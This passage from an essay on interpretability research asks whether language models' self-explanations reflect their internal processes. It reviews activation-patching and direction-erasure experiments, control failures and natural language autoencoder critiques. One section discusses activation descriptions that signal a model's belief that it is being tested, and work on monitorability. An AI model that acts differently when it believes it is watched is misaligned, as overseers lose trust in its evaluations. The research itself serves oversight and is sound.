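**Transport.** Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the explanation's word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. This looks like a substantial effect until one compares it with the control. Activations from a run where the expert had chosen another option moved the probabilities by 0.189. The effect splits into a generic part *G* and a part *C* that depends on the expert's choice:

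*G* = (0.189 + 0.194) / 2 = 0.1915

*C* = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025

Almost all of the movement was generic. Eftekharizadeh traced it to an error in aligning the two texts, which had put activations for the expert's sentence in the wrong places. After the correction, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

### A direction that predicts the cue but may not carry it

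For recoverability, Eftekharizadeh modeled the activation *h* for question *i* and recommended option *c* as the sum of a part due to the question, a part due to the option and an error:

*h*ᵢ꜀ = αᵢ + β꜀ + ε

Subtracting the activations from two runs of the same question, each with a different recommendation, cancels αᵢ and leaves the difference between the two options. The fitted differences give a direction *v* for every pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in new questions (*R*² = 0.95), so the activations clearly encoded the expert's recommendation.

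To see whether the explanation used this information, Eftekharizadeh erased the part of the activation that lay along the direction:

*h* ← *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩*v*

The explanation's word probabilities moved by only 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the recommendation itself. This was the largest effect of any direction fitted to the expert's choice in the final tests across all models, and it was reliably larger than the effect of a random direction that matched the activations' overall pattern of variation. A researcher who had used only that random direction as a control could have reported that the explanation draws on the expert's choice.

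The result failed the scrambled-label control, however. Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option labels for each question, fitted a new direction with the same procedure, and erased that direction instead of the original. Across three runs, erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the original effect. The rule fixed in advance required the control to reproduce less than half, even at the top of its 95 percent interval.

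This control may be too strict. Shuffling changes the labels but not the activation differences, and nearly all the variation in those differences reflects the expert's choice. A direction built from them probably still overlaps with the directions that encode the choice, so erasing it may remove some of the same information. The original direction also had a reliably larger effect than the one built from shuffled labels in two of the three runs. But an effect of 0.28 percent would provide little evidence about how models explain themselves, even if all of it were genuine.

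The other two models in the main study failed in different ways. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the expert's choice with another had an effect of about 0.01 percent, too small to distinguish from the controls.

### One pass, and what the failures mean

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion on one measure. Eftekharizadeh replaced the expert's choice with the value from a run where the expert had chosen another option, rather than erasing it. This moved the probabilities by 0.00047, a larger shift than with either control in all three runs.

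But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled-label control and about twelve times as much as the random one. All the directions had the same length, but an edit's size also depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. A larger edit could have a larger effect regardless of the information it carries. Changing the expert's choice also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Eftekharizadeh reports that the result met the criterion, gives both alternative explanations, and leaves the criterion unchanged.

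The results for this model also show that being able to recover information from a model's activations indicates little about how much that information influences its answers. The expert's sentence moved this model's answers by 30 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 64, but the expert's choice was almost equally easy to recover from the two models' activations (*R*² of 0.94 and 0.95).

When a result fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that causal use is "not established". The experiments edited one direction at one position, or copied whole components, but a model might carry the information across several positions or in a form that no single direction captures. They also edited the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to recover. This was layer 2 or 3, near the input, and the explanation may depend on a later layer. Some of the explanations were also for answers the model would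 not have given, because the experiment assigned the expert's option even to models that had resisted it.

The studies by Atkinson and colleagues and by Eftekharizadeh are compatible. One found shared weights after long training on a particular kind of preference. The other looked for a specific influence in models without such training and found no convincing sign of it. Together they suggest that grounded reports are possible but should not be assumed.

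### Descriptions that identify an activation without explaining it

Another approach has a model describe activations in plain language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Anthropic's post introducing the method, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the text can't be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The researchers instead judge the text by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation.

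The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text was no help. Three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They imagine a description that makes two claims: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the reconstruction score.

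Some experimental evidence fits this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Chalnev's finding that descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that activations could be described and rebuilt successfully, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better at sorting them.

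Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from the descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score partly reflects whether claims are true. But deleting false claims on a related subject did more harm than deleting false claims on an unrelated one, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a false claim can therefore raise the score by being close to the truth. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what an activation does.

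Researchers can test such claims by intervening. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of one activation mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. This supports the claim about the plan in a way that a reconstruction score can't, because it tests a prediction about what the model will write.

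The same check is harder for claims about whether a model believes it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned this belief more often in test conversations than in real ones, as accurate descriptions would. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely responds to artificial-looking prompts would show the same difference. The researchers who built the method advise treating its descriptions as hypotheses. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) cites their warning that the training objective does not force the descriptions to be faithful.

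### Whether internal tests escape the charge

Parcalabescu and Frank object to tests that compare outputs only with other outputs. Internal tests avoid this objection because they measure or change something inside the model. But different processes can give the same result, so the argument behind the objection applies to any measurement that records less than the whole process. For example, a direction can reveal the expert's choice even if the explanation doesn't use that direction. Similarly, it can be possible to reconstruct an activation from a description that is wrong about what the activation does.

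If that is a good reason to say behavioral tests measure only self-consistency, then attribution similarity measures only shared weights, and reconstruction measures only identification. The same caution applies to NeuroFaith's search for Ingmar Bergman in a model's activations, which gives evidence that the information can be recovered from them but not that the model uses it.

An internal result is convincing when it confirms a specific prediction that would probably have failed if the claim were false. In Anthropic's work on addition, for example, researchers swapped one addition feature for another, which changed Claude's predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A random disturbance might also have changed the year, but it would have been unlikely to produce the digit they expected. They read the result from the model's output, so the evidence was as behavioral as in any counterfactual test,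 except that they had edited an activation instead of the text.

The main advantage of looking inside a model is that researchers can edit its activations in ways that no change to the prompt can reproduce. Mohammad and colleagues' theorem shows that a test can detect only the differences its interventions bring out, so these added interventions can separate some processes that behavioral tests can't. The theorem still applies to the larger set of interventions, because two processes may respond alike to every edit a researcher tries. The researcher still has to decide which edits would tell them apart.
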